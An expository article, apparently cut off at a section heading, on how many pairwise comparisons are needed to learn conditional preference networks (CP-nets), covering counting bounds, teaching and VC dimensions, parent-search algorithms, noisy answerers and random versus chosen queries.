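# How many human comparisons it takes to learn conditional preferences

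## What is a conditional preference structure, and what counts as pinning it down?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions. Decision analysts do it in interviews, and online shops and recommender systems do it with software. The simplest question is which of two things the person prefers, and each answer is called a *comparison*. Many preferences are conditional, meaning that they change with circumstances. For example, a diner may want white wine with fish and red wine with meat, so no answer about wine alone describes what the diner wants. A learner has to find out which circumstances matter as well as what the person prefers in each. The number of comparisons this takes, and how much it depends on which pairs the person sees, are known exactly in some cases and only roughly in others.

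In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) list asking few questions among the main aims of elicitation, because answering takes people time and patience. The number of questions also matters for AI systems that learn from human judgments. Developers of language models have people compare pairs of responses, and use the answers to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score. Their data sets contain thousands to millions of comparisons. If learning human preferences takes more comparisons than that, or different ones, a system can fit its data well and still act on preferences that nobody has.

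### An example with three attributes

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2004) sets out the standard model of such preferences, the conditional preference network or CP-net. One of its examples is an evening outfit with three attributes, each with two values: the jacket is black or white, the pants are black or white, and the shirt is red or white. A complete outfit is an *outcome*, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. The wearer always prefers a black jacket to a white one and black pants to white ones. The preferred shirt depends on the jacket and pants. The wearer prefers a red shirt when they are the same colour, because a white one would look too colourless, and a white shirt when they differ, because a red one would be too flashy.

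The jacket and the pants are the *parents* of the shirt, because the preference about the shirt depends on them. A CP-net is a graph with an arrow from each parent to the attribute that depends on it, together with a conditional preference table for every attribute. Each table has one row for each combination of the parents' values. The wearer's three tables have six rows in all:

| Attribute | Circumstances | Preference, all else equal |
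|---|---|---|
| Jacket | any | black over white |
| Pants | any | black over white |
| Shirt | black jacket, black pants | red over white |
| Shirt | black jacket, white pants | white over red |
| Shirt | white jacket, black pants | white over red |
| Shirt | white jacket, white pants | red over white |

The words "all else equal" carry much of the meaning. Boutilier and colleagues borrow an illustration from the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. Hansson did not mean that any round table beats any square one, whatever its price or wood. The claim covered only tables that are otherwise much alike. In symbols, let *x* and *x′* be two values of an attribute, *u* a setting of its parents, and *y* and *y′* any two settings of all the remaining attributes. The attribute has the right parents when

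*x u y* ≻ *x′ u y* if and only if *x u y′* ≻ *x′ u y′*,

where ≻ means "is preferred to". Once the parents have their values, nothing else can reverse the preference.

A pair of outcomes that differ in exactly one attribute is a *swap*. The eight outfits form 28 pairs, of which 12 are swaps, and the six rows determine the preference in all 12. The jacket row determines four swaps, one for each combination of pants and shirt. The pants row determines another four, and each shirt row determines only one. Much of the research on learning CP-nets considers only swaps, partly for the sake of the person answering. *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) cites an observation from Green and Srinivasan that people can meaningfully compare only outcomes that differ on very few attributes.

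When two outfits differ in more than one attribute, any preference between them comes from a chain of swaps that each change one attribute. For example, a white suit with a red shirt improves when the jacket changes to black, by the jacket row, and improves again when the pants change to black, by the pants row. The black suit with the red shirt is therefore preferred to the white suit with the red shirt, although no row compares the two directly. Boutilier and colleagues proved that, when the graph has no cycles, such chains yield every preference that follows from the tables.

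The result is a partial order. The black suit with a red shirt ranks highest, followed by the black suit with a white shirt. The white suit with a white shirt ranks lowest, just below the white suit with a red shirt. The four outfits in between have a jacket and pants of different colours, and they form two separate branches. For example, the tables don't rank a white jacket, black pants and a red shirt against a black jacket, white pants and a white shirt, because every chain of improvements from either outfit leads to the black suits without passing through the other. The first outfit goes against two of the wearer's preferences (jacket and shirt) and the second against only one (pants), but this doesn't decide between them because the tables contain no weights. Four of the 28 pairs are unranked in this way, and six complete rankings of the eight outfits agree with the tables.

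Sometimes the tables imply more than one would expect. In another example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish soup and red with the vegetable soup. Those three rows are enough to rank all four dinners: fish soup with white wine, fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, vegetable soup with white. Getting the soup wrong is worse than getting the wine wrong, although the diner never said so. The all-else-equal reading makes a parent outweigh the attribute that depends on it, which is a substantive assumption about people. A diner who cares most about matching soup and wine would prefer vegetable soup to fish soup if the wine is red. That diner's soup and wine preferences depend on each other, which puts a cycle in the graph. Tables with cycles may contradict one another. Most results on learning concern acyclic tables,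 which are always consistent with at least one ranking.

### Three goals

Two CP-nets can describe the same preferences, so we need a single target before we can ask how many comparisons it takes to find it. For example, adding shoes as a parent of the shirt and writing each shirt row twice, once for heels and once for flats, doesn't change the preferences. Koriche and Zanuttini proved that, among all the acyclic CP-nets that describe a given set of preferences, exactly one is smallest. *Exact identification* means finding that network, with exactly the parents that affect each preference and every row correct.

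A learner may try only to predict most new comparisons. The usual formal version of this goal is "probably approximately correct" learning. The learner sees comparisons drawn at random and must, with high probability, end up with a model that errs on only a small fraction of further comparisons drawn in the same way. Suppose a learner gets everything about the evening outfits right except the shirt that goes with an all-white suit. It then mispredicts one of the 12 swaps. If all swaps are equally likely to come up, the model is right about 92% of the time, which meets a target of 90% but falls short of exact identification. The same model does worse if the wearer often goes out in white, because its accuracy depends on how the comparisons are drawn.

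Often the purpose is just to choose well. For a known CP-net, Boutilier and colleagues find the best outcome in a single sweep from parents to children, giving each attribute the value preferred under the choices already made. A learner who knows only that the jacket and pants come before the shirt can run the same sweep by asking questions. It asks whether the person prefers a black or white jacket, then black or white pants, and, if both answers are black, a red or white shirt. With three answers, the learner finds the best of the eight outfits, but three of the four rows in the shirt's preference table remain unknown. If the black jacket is at the cleaner's, the learner must ask again to find out which shirt goes with a white jacket and black pants. Alanazi and colleagues defend learning the full model because a person's favourite items may not be available, and because a full model is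 easier to adapt when preferences change.

### Three kinds of answerer

The number of comparisons needed depends as much on the person answering as on the goal. Most exact results assume that this person never makes mistakes, so one comparison is enough to establish which option in a pair they prefer.

A more lifelike answerer errs at random, and independently each time. The most common description of such a person is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns every outcome *i* a score *s*ᵢ, and the chance of preferring *i* to *j* depends only on the difference between their scores:

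P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A score difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 0.1 gives about 52.5%. The *gap*, written Δ, is the distance of this probability from one half, so it is 0.23 in the first case and 0.025 in the second. Besides being random, the model differs from a CP-net because its scores put every pair in order. A learner who fits scores to the evening outfits will therefore also rank the four pairs that the wearer's tables leave open.

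A learner can overcome random errors by repeating comparisons. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) deals with a simple case, in which every comparison comes out wrong with the same probability *p*, below one half. To sort *m* items, a learner can use any efficient sorting method, repeat each comparison a number of times proportional to log *m*, and take the majority result. This raises the number of comparisons from the order of *m* log *m* to the order of *m* (log *m*)². The paper's bounds are tighter and approach the error-free figure as *p* approaches zero.

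Repeating a comparison doesn't help when the person makes the same mistake each time. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies how to find the most likely order from such answers, and notes that the true order can't be recovered when there are many items. Two neighbours in the true ranking compare the same way with every other item, so only their direct comparison can show which ranks higher, and no other answer can correct it if it is wrong. A nearly correct order is still possible. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that, for error rates below one quarter, very probably puts every item within a distance of order log *m* of its true place. It also proves that no method can guarantee a better order of growth.

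For CP-nets, Alanazi and colleagues consider a harsher version, in which an adversary picks in advance a set of swaps that the person will always answer wrongly. With *n* attributes and at most *k* parents per attribute, exact identification becomes impossible once the adversary may corrupt 2^(*n*−1−*k*) swaps, because that many swaps depend on a single row of a table with *k* parents. The evening outfits have *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, so one answer about the shirt that is always wrong is enough to prevent identification. Each extra attribute that doesn't affect the shirt preference, such as shoes or a hat, doubles the number of swaps that depend on a shirt row, so the learner can ask the same question using a different pair. Alanazi and colleagues point out that a learner may have to vary the pairs anyway, since people dislike hearing the same question twice.

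### The counting bound

A simple argument gives a minimum that no choice of questions can beat. Suppose *N* structures are possible and the answerer never errs. A yes-or-no answer divides the structures still in play into those that agree with "yes" and those that agree with "no", and the larger group holds at least half of them. In the worst case the truth lies in the larger group every time, so that after *q* answers at least *N*/2^*q* candidates remain. Getting down to one takes

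*q* ≥ log₂ *N*

answers, even for a learner who chooses each question in the light of all the earlier answers. In the language of information theory, one yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and singling out one of *N* possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits.

Using the bound requires counting the possible structures. Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017) counted acyclic CP-nets with yes-or-no attributes, complete tables and no limit on the number of parents in *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets*. There are 488 for three attributes. Since log₂ 488 is about 8.9, identifying one of them takes at least 9 answers in the worst case, and 12 always suffice because there are only 12 swaps to ask about. A learner who already knew which attributes were parents of the shirt would need only six answers, one for each row, so not knowing the graph adds at least three.

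The table below sets the bound for CP-nets beside the bound for an arbitrary ranking of the same outcomes.

| Attributes | Outcomes | Possible CP-nets | Minimum answers, CP-net | Number of swaps | Minimum answers, arbitrary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 488 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 481,776 | 19 | 32 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | about 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 38 | 80 | 118 |
| 7 | 128 | about 5.2 × 10⁴¹ | 139 | 448 | 717 |

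The minimum number of comparisons needed to learn a CP-net roughly doubles with each new attribute when every attribute can depend on all the others. This is why researchers usually limit the number of parents each attribute can have.

An arbitrary ranking has no structure. A list of 1,000 items can be in any of 1,000! orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1), and log₂ of that number is about 8,530, so learning the order takes at least that many answers, out of 499,500 possible pairs. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, comes close to this bound, never using more than 8,977 comparisons. The bound can also be very weak, as when the learner only needs to find the favourite among 1,000 unstructured items. There are 1,000 possibilities, so the bound is 10 answers, but the true number is 999 because each of the other items has to lose at least one comparison before the learner can rule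 it out. Sharper limits for CP-nets come from measures such as the VC dimension and the teaching dimension, which take account of what the permitted questions can reveal.

Assuming that preferences have a simple structure can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 outcomes, and learning an arbitrary ranking of those takes about 8,770 answers. If the learner can assume that the preference on each attribute doesn't depend on the others, only 2¹⁰ structures are possible, and ten answers identify the right one. But those ten answers order only the pairs in which one outcome is at least as good on every attribute, about 11% of the 523,776 pairs. In the remaining pairs, each outcome is better on some attribute, and the person's choice is still unknown.

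## How many error-free answers identify a conditional preference network?

A learner who knows that no preference depends on another attribute needs one answer per attribute. A learner who doesn't know this must also find out which attributes depend on which. The number of answers this takes depends mainly on *k*, the largest number of parents that an attribute may have. The exact results apply to a person who never makes mistakes and compares only swaps.

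### Two measures of difficulty

Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* studies several kinds of question that a learner can ask, and research on CP-nets uses two of them. In a *membership query*, the learner picks two outcomes and asks whether the person prefers the first to the second. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete model of the person's preferences, and the person either confirms it or gives one counterexample, a pair of outcomes that the model gets wrong.

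The counting bound can be far below the number of membership queries needed. Suppose a host knows that a guest is allergic to at most one of 31 foods. There are 32 possibilities, so the counting bound is five answers. But if the host can ask about only one food at a time and the guest has no allergy, each "no" rules out only one food, so the host needs all 31 questions to be sure.

Goldman and Kearns (1992) introduced a measure of this difficulty in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. A teacher who knows the truth picks questions and gives the correct answers until only one possibility fits them. Teaching that the guest is allergic to peanuts takes one example, and teaching that the guest has no allergy takes 31. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the number of examples it takes to teach its hardest member, which here is 31.

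No learner can succeed with fewer membership queries than that. Suppose a host claimed to have identified the guest without allergies after 20 questions. If another possibility fitted the same answers, the host could not rule it out. If none did, a teacher could have used those 20 questions as a lesson, but no lesson that short exists.

The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of questions whose answers can come out in every combination. For the guest it is 1, since the answer about peanuts may be yes or no but the answers about peanuts and milk can't both be yes. The two measures are closer in an example from Alanazi and colleagues. In terms of allergies, the guest has at most three among five foods. The teaching dimension is then 5, and the VC dimension is 3 because any three answers can come out in all eight combinations but four can't all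 be yes.

If *d* answers can come out in every combination, there are at least 2^*d* possibilities, so the counting bound requires at least *d* membership queries. This argument doesn't apply to equivalence queries, because the person's choice of counterexample gives more information than a yes or no. The host can propose "no allergies", and the guest will either confirm this or name the food. That one question replaces 31 membership queries. But a learner who mixes both kinds of query still needs at least log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, times as many queries as the VC dimension (Auer and Long, 1999, *Structural Results About On-Line Learning Models with and Without Queries*). Equivalence queries can therefore keep the number of questions small when the teaching dimension is large, but not when the VC dimension is large.

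Alanazi and colleagues calculated both measures for acyclic CP-nets with complete tables. With *n* yes-or-no attributes and no limit on parents, the VC dimension is 2^*n* − 1 and the teaching dimension is *n* · 2^(*n*−1). For the evening outfits, which have three attributes, the values are 7 and 12.

The 7 comes from the largest possible network. One attribute has no parents, another has one and the third has two, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 rows, and the preference in each row can go either way. With any eight swaps, at least one combination of answers is impossible. If we draw the eight outfits as points and the swaps as lines between them, some of the lines must form a closed loop. Some combination of answers would then make the preferences run in a circle, which no consistent model can have.

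The 12 comes from a wearer whose preference for each garment never depends on the others. Any swap the learner skips might be an exception, such as a white shirt being better only with a white jacket and white pants, so the learner needs the answers to all 12 swaps. The counting bound put the worst case between 9 and 12 comparisons, and the teaching dimension shows that it is 12.

Networks with fewer dependencies thus take more examples to confirm. For three attributes, Alanazi and colleagues found that 7 examples are enough to teach a network with as many dependencies as possible, while a network with only one dependency takes 10. Each dependency rules out others because the graph has no cycles, so a learner who knows that the shirt depends on the jacket also knows that the jacket doesn't depend on the shirt. By the same reasoning, the evening outfits take 8 examples, 4 about the shirt and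 2 each about the jacket and the pants.

### At most one parent

Alanazi and colleagues give an algorithm that uses only comparisons and works when the learner knows that each attribute has at most one parent. For each attribute, it starts with two comparisons between that attribute's two values. The first holds every other attribute at one value, and the second switches them all to their opposite values. If the attribute has a parent, the parent's value changes between the comparisons, and the person's preference changes with it. So if the two answers agree, the attribute has no parent. If they conflict, the algorithm finds the parent by repeatedly halving the list of candidates.

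Koriche and Zanuttini use flight bookings with six attributes as an example, and one preference from it shows the method. The traveller prefers business class on a night flight, so they can sleep, and economy class on a day flight. The learner doesn't know that this preference depends on the time of departure. Each row below is one comparison between business and economy class, with the other five attributes held fixed.

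| Comparison | Airline | Leaves before the event | Seat | Route | Time | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | British Airways | one day | window | direct | day | economy |
| Second test | Delta | two days | aisle | indirect | night | business |
| First search | Delta | two days | aisle | direct | day | economy |
| Second search | British Airways | one day | window | indirect | day | economy |

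The tests conflict, so one of the five other attributes is the parent. In the first search question, the learner changes the airline, the departure date and the seat, and the traveller still prefers economy, so the parent is either the route or the time. Changing only the route doesn't change the preference either, so the parent is the time. This also completes the table for ticket class, because the first test gives the preference for day flights and the second gives it for night flights.

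Over all the attributes, the algorithm needs at most

2*n* + *e* · log₂ *n*

comparisons, where *e* is the number of dependencies and we round each search up to a whole number. The teaching dimension of this class is 2*n*, since even a person with no dependencies must answer two questions about each attribute before the learner can rule out a parent. Alanazi and colleagues conclude that the algorithm uses at most about *e* · log₂ *n* comparisons more than the best possible one.

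The counting bound shows that the algorithm is closer to optimal than that. There are (*n* + 1)^(*n*−1) ways to give each of *n* attributes at most one parent without making a cycle. Once its parent, if any, is fixed, each attribute has two possible tables. There are therefore 2^*n* · (*n* + 1)^(*n*−1) networks, which gives a minimum of *n* + (*n* − 1) · log₂(*n* + 1) comparisons. Apart from rounding, the algorithm's worst case exceeds this minimum by fewer than *n* comparisons, so most of the comparisons used to search for parents are unavoidable.

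The method also works for attributes with more than two values, but it needs more comparisons. If every attribute has four values, the learner needs four test situations so that each value of a possible parent occurs in one of them. In each situation, sorting the four values takes up to five comparisons. The learner therefore needs up to 20 comparisons per attribute before any search, compared with two for yes-or-no attributes.

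### Several parents

Two tests are not enough if an attribute may have two parents. The wearer of the evening outfits prefers a red shirt with an all-black suit and also with an all-white one. The answers to both tests about the shirt are therefore the same, although the preferred shirt color depends on both the jacket and the pants.

The learner needs test situations in which any two of the other attributes show all four combinations of their values. For *k* parents, any *k* attributes must show all 2^*k* combinations. A collection of situations with this property is a *universal set*. Suppose the outfit also includes shoes, which are either heels or flats. There are eight combinations of jacket, pants and shoes, but four of them already form a universal set for *k* = 2:

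| Situation | Jacket | Pants | Shoes | Preferred shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black | black | heels | red |
| 2 | white | black | flats | white |
| 3 | black | white | flats | white |
| 4 | white | white | heels | red |

Any two of the columns for jacket, pants and shoes contain all four combinations. If the wearer preferred the same shirt in all four situations, the learner could conclude that the shirt has no parents. Here the answers differ, so Alanazi and colleagues have the learner search between two situations with different answers, such as 1 and 2, which differ in the jacket and the shoes. The learner asks which shirt the wearer prefers with a white jacket, black pants and heels. The wearer prefers a white shirt, so the jacket is a parent.

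Next, the learner groups the four answers by jacket. The two answers for a black jacket (situations 1 and 3) still conflict, so the shirt must have a second parent. One more comparison, with a black jacket, white pants and heels, shows that the second parent is the pants. The shirt now has two parents, the most allowed, and the four original answers fill all four rows of its table.

The learner has used six comparisons on the shirt. If the wearer always prefers black jackets, black pants and heels, it needs four for each of the other three attributes, for a total of 18. That is just over half of the 32 possible swaps for four attributes.

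The reduction in comparisons is much greater for larger problems, because universal sets grow slowly with *n*. For a fixed *k* of two or more, the smallest one has a size proportional to log *n*. As *k* rises, this size grows at least as fast as 2^*k* and at most as fast as *k* · 2^*k*. The number of comparisons is roughly *n* times this size, plus log₂ *n* for each dependency. The best earlier bound that Alanazi and colleagues found grew as *n*^(*k*+1).

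For many combinations of *n* and *k*, a probabilistic argument proves that small universal sets exist, but mathematicians don't know how to construct one. Alanazi and colleagues therefore also calculate how many comparisons are needed with explicit constructions, which are somewhat larger. With 800 attributes and up to three parents each, one construction has 800 situations. Using it for every attribute would take 640,000 comparisons before the first search, which is far too many for a person, though a tiny fraction of the swaps.

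### Twenty attributes

Twenty yes-or-no attributes make 1,048,576 outcomes and 10,485,760 swaps. If the learner knows there are no dependencies, 20 comparisons are necessary and sufficient.

If each attribute has at most one parent, the learner asks 40 test questions. At most 19 attributes can have a parent, since a network without cycles has at least one attribute without one. Each search for a parent starts with 19 candidates and takes at most five questions, so the total is at most 40 + 19 × 5 = 135. The teaching dimension gives a minimum of 40 and the counting bound raises this to 104, so the worst case lies between 104 and 135.

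If each attribute has at most two parents, eight test situations per attribute are enough. Each of the 19 other attributes is assigned a different set of four situations from the last seven, which is possible because there are 35 such sets. It takes its second value in those four situations and its first value in the rest. Any two attributes then appear in all four combinations of values. Both take their first value in situation 1, and both take their second value in at least one other situation, because two sets of four out of seven must overlap. Each also takes its second value somewhere the other doesn't, because the sets are different but equally large. Testing all 20 attributes therefore takes 20 × 8 = 160 questions. A network of this kind has at most 37 dependencies, so the searches add at most 185 more.

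If a variable can have any number of parents, the teaching dimension is 20 × 2¹⁹, the total number of swaps. At five seconds per answer and eight hours a day, the comparisons would take about five years.

| Parents allowed per attribute | No method can guarantee success with fewer than | Always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 104 | 135 |
| 2 | 157 | 345 |
| 19 (no limit) | 10,485,760 | 10,485,760 |

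The 157 comes from counting only networks in which every parent appears before its children in a fixed list of the attributes, so the true minimum may be higher.

For a person with no conditional preferences, these methods need 20 comparisons if the learner allows for no parents, 40 if it allows for one, 160 if it allows for two, and more than ten million if it sets no limit. Nearly all the extra comparisons rule out dependencies that don't exist.

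A learner who assumes a small *k* to reduce the number of questions may not notice if the assumption is wrong. Suppose a learner allows each attribute at most one parent in the original example of three-attribute evening outfits. The six test answers agree in pairs, so the learner concludes that the wearer always prefers a red shirt. This model fits every answer but gets two of the 12 swaps wrong, those in which the jacket and pants have different colours. To detect the mistake, the learner would have to ask questions that are unnecessary if the assumption is true.

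For a fixed *k*, the number of comparisons needed rises only a little faster than the number of attributes. When each attribute has one parent, going from 20 attributes to 40 raises the upper limit from 135 to 314 comparisons, and 1,000 attributes take at most 11,990. Raising *k* increases the number much more, because each further parent at least doubles the number of combinations that the test situations must cover. Alanazi and colleagues suggest that a simpler, approximate model may be better to learn when preferences seem to need many parents, partly because a very complex model may overfit the answers.

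### Proposing a complete model

Real product descriptions may contain thousands of attributes, most of which don't matter to a given person. Even two questions about each would be too many. Koriche and Zanuttini designed an algorithm for this situation that uses equivalence queries as well as comparisons. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

In their example, a household robot lays out clothes for a woman named Susan, who has the evening outfit preferences and doesn't mind which coat, hat or shoes she wears. If an outfit is unsuitable, she changes one item, and this change is a counterexample to the robot's current model. Suppose the robot has learned only that she prefers a black jacket. One evening it lays out a black jacket, black pants and a white shirt, and Susan changes the shirt to red. The robot adds the row "red over white" to its model and stores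 the outfit that led to it.

The next time, the black pants are in the wash, so the robot lays out a black jacket, white pants and a red shirt. Susan changes the shirt to white. This contradicts the new row, so the shirt must depend on something that differs between this outfit and the stored one. Using two comparisons, the robot finds by binary search that the shirt depends on the pants. It splits the row in two: red over white with black pants, and white over red with white pants. A later counterexample, when Susan has to wear a white jacket, will show that the jacket matters too.

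Each counterexample leads to a new row or a new parent, and the learner never adds a parent that the true network lacks. The number of proposals is therefore at most the number of rows plus dependencies, plus one for the final confirmation. The learner uses comparisons only to search for parents, so it needs at most *e* times log₂ *n*, rounded up, where *e* is the number of dependencies and *n* is the number of attributes. Susan's network has six rows and two dependencies, so the robot needs at most nine proposals. It needs at most six comparisons with six attributes, and at most 20 with 1,000 attributes, of which 997 are irrelevant.

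No algorithm can achieve this with comparisons alone. Alanazi and colleagues give the example of a person who has no preference about any attribute. The model is empty, but the learner has to ask about every attribute to establish this, just as the host has to ask about every food. With an equivalence query, the learner proposes the empty model and the person confirms it. When a proposed model is wrong, the counterexample leads the learner to attributes that matter. Comparisons are still needed because equivalence queries alone can't identify acyclic CP-nets efficiently.

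People may not be able to answer equivalence queries. For a network with 20 attributes, answering "yes" truthfully means confirming that the network is right about more than ten million swaps. Alanazi and colleagues know of real uses only where a computer program gives the answer, as in the formal verification of software, and think it unreasonable to expect shoppers to check a whole network. Koriche and Zanuttini have a less demanding interpretation, in which the learner observes what the person does and treats every wrong prediction as a counterexample, so the limit on proposals becomes a limit on mistakes. Alanazi and colleagues reply that a shop's system is meant to predict the best product, so there is no reason for it to keep predicting preferences between arbitrary pairs.

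The reading in terms of mistakes seems sound to me as mathematics, but it gives up exact identification.

Susan's robot gets no signal when its model is complete. If she never has to wear a white jacket, the robot can learn only one more thing, that she prefers black pants. After that it will make no more mistakes, but it will never learn that her jacket affects which shirt she prefers.

Koriche and Zanuttini also have a version for networks with at most one parent per attribute, which accepts counterexamples whose two options differ in several attributes, such as a traveller's choice between two very different flights. It uses four test comparisons for each relevant attribute, where Alanazi and colleagues use two, because it allows for people who have no preference in some circumstances. Someone who doesn't prefer business to economy class may not prefer economy either, so the learner must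 ask in both directions. When Alanazi and colleagues allow for missing preferences, their limit also doubles, from 135 to 270 comparisons for 20 attributes.

Koriche and Zanuttini judged their main algorithm by comparing the number of answers it needs with a lower bound based on the VC dimension. They concluded that it exceeded the minimum only by a small term that depends on the number of dependencies. Alanazi and colleagues found that the formula behind this comparison overestimates the VC dimension when *k* is large. For 20 attributes with no limit on parents, it gives at least 5,242,490, but the true value is 1,048,575. The formula seems to assume that ten attributes could each have the other 19 as parents, but only one can in a network without cycles.

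The correction doesn't affect the algorithm or the limits on how many questions it asks, but it weakens the claim that the algorithm is nearly optimal. In the 20-attribute case, the corrected lower bound is about 435,000 questions of both kinds together, and the algorithm may use about 1,050,000, nearly all of them proposals, so it is within a factor of about 2.4 of the minimum. Even with equivalence queries, the number of questions needed to learn unrestricted networks still doubles with every added attribute.

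### Pairs that differ in more than one attribute

It makes sense to ask only about swaps because the preferences on swaps determine the whole CP-net. A computer can also check a model against them quickly, whereas checking it against arbitrary pairs is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known. Alanazi and colleagues add that swaps are easier for people to compare.

A learner who may ask about any pair can still ask only about swaps, so the numbers of comparisons that suffice for swaps are still enough. The lower bounds may fall, because the teaching dimension was calculated only for swaps. The counting bound holds for yes-or-no questions about any pair, so with 20 attributes and at most one parent each, using other pairs could reduce the worst case to 104 comparisons at best. With no limit on parents, the counting bound is at least 1,048,575 comparisons, a tenth of the number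 of swaps, which leaves more room for savings. Alanazi and colleagues leave open how much of this saving is possible.

Comparing pairs other than swaps can reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup and white wine to red, whatever the other choice is. Confirming this with swaps takes all four of them. But if either attribute depended on the other, the tables would rank all four dinners from best to worst. The learner can therefore ask whether the diner prefers fish soup with red wine or vegetable soup with white wine. If the diner answers that neither is better, then neither attribute depends on the other, and one more comparison identifies the network.

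But a real diner will probably pick one of the two dinners. Someone who cares more about soup than wine will choose the fish soup with red wine, and a learner that assumes this choice follows from the tables will wrongly infer that the wine preference depends on the soup. Swaps avoid this confusion because the person never has to give up one thing for another, but that also means they can't show how the person would make such a choice. For a person with no conditional preferences among 20 attributes, the answers to swaps leave more than 99% of the pairs of outcomes undecided. To predict those choices, the learner has to know how much each attribute matters.

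## What is lost if the learner cannot choose the questions?

The learners in the previous section chose which pairs to ask about, but often a learner can't. An online shop sees only what its customers buy, and a developer may have to work with comparisons that somebody else collected. The number of comparisons needed then depends on how they are selected. If an adversary picks them, the learner may need an enormous number. If they are random, it may need only about three times as many as when it chooses them, but it can miss preferences that apply in rare circumstances.

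### Counterexamples that reveal almost nothing

Koriche and Zanuttini proved that no learner can identify acyclic CP-nets efficiently from equivalence queries alone, even if every counterexample is a swap. Their proof relies on a preference with a rare exception. Suppose a booking system describes flights by 1,024 yes-or-no attributes, one of which is the ticket class. A traveller prefers economy to business class unless ten particular attributes are all "yes". The learner knows everything except which ten, leaving about 3.3 × 10²³ possibilities. For *n* attributes, the proof uses log₂ *n* of these hidden parents, here ten, because the table for ticket class then has only *n* rows.

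The learner proposes a model, and an adversary looks for the counterexample that rules out the fewest possibilities. If the model always predicts economy, the adversary presents a flight with "yes" for every attribute. The traveller prefers business class on that flight whichever ten attributes matter, so the counterexample rules out none of the possible sets of ten.

Suppose instead that the model predicts business class in some circumstances. A table with *p* parents has 2^*p* rows, so a model with about a million rows can give ticket class at most 20 parents. The adversary presents a flight that fits those circumstances and has "no" for every attribute outside those 20, and reports that the traveller prefers economy. This rules out only the candidates whose ten attributes are all among the 20. There are at most 184,756 of these, so in the worst case the learner needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ proposals.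 Such a counterexample is called an *approximate fingerprint* because hardly any of the candidates share the model's prediction for that flight. Koriche and Zanuttini showed that the number of proposals eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*. A learner that can also ask for comparisons needs at most 100 comparisons to find the ten attributes, ten for each binary search.

The proof depends on the limit on the model's size. Without it, the learner could propose a model that gives, for each flight, the preference found in most of the remaining candidates. Any counterexample would then rule out at least half of the candidates, so 78 counterexamples would be enough. But as a CP-net, this model would give ticket class 1,023 parents and a table with 2¹⁰²³ rows. The theorem therefore applies to learners that have to write their models down.

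The problem remains even if each attribute has at most one parent, as long as counterexamples can be arbitrary pairs. Koriche and Zanuttini consider attributes that form a single chain, each depending on the one before it, in an unknown order. With 20 attributes, an adversary choosing the counterexamples can always find a pair that rules out at most about one order in 185,000.

### Random comparisons

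Customers don't normally choose their purchases to mislead a shop's software, so random comparisons may better describe the data it receives. The learner can also replace equivalence queries with random comparisons, testing its model on one after another until it finds a mistake. A model that is wrong more than 10% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 such tests in a row.

In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the target is an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Whatever the source of the comparisons, the number needed is of the order of

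(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Alanazi and colleagues proved that the VC dimension of acyclic CP-nets with *n* yes-or-no attributes and at most *k* parents per attribute is at least (*n* − *k*)2^*k* + 2^*k* − 1. With 20 attributes and at most one parent each, this is 39. For 90% accuracy with 95% certainty (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) ≈ 3), the sample-size formula gives (39 + 3)/0.1 = 420 comparisons. For 99% accuracy, it gives 4,200. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the formula leaves out a constant factor and the VC dimension may be higher than 39.

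The formula has to hold even for the worst source of comparisons. If all swaps are equally likely, 382 are enough to find the exact network with 95% certainty. Each attribute has 40 possible tables: two without a parent, and two for each of the 19 possible parents. Each of the 39 wrong tables conflicts with at least half the swaps about that attribute, or one in 40 of all swaps. The chance that a given wrong table fits all 382 random swaps is therefore at most (39/40)³⁸², about 0.00006. The 20 attributes have 780 wrong tables in total, so the chance that any of them fits every swap is below 5%.

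The same calculation works for other limits on the number of parents:

| Parents allowed per attribute | Chosen swaps, exact network | Random swaps, exact network with 95% certainty | PAC formula, 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 117 | 230 |
| 1 | 135 | 382 | 420 |
| 2 | 345 | 1,070 | 780 |
| 19 (no limit) | 10,485,760 | about 200 million | about 10.5 million |

With one or two parents, random swaps raise the number of comparisons that is always enough by a factor of about three. With no limit on parents, the factor is about 19, because the learner may need to see every swap and the last few take a long time to appear. Approximate learning helps little in that case, since the PAC formula gives about as many comparisons as there are swaps.

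Random swaps work well for small tables because every row comes up often. They work less well for the traveller with ten hidden conditions, because all ten hold on only one random flight in 1,024. A model that always predicts economy is then right about ticket class 99.9% of the time, which is enough for a learner aiming for 99% accuracy. A learner that must identify the preferences exactly has to find the exception, and it needs about 3,070 random comparisons of ticket class to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If the comparisons are spread evenly over all 1,024 attributes, it needs about 3.1 million.

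The guarantee also no longer holds if the comparisons start to come from a different distribution, for example when a traveller who rarely flew at night takes a job that requires it.

### Finding a network that fits

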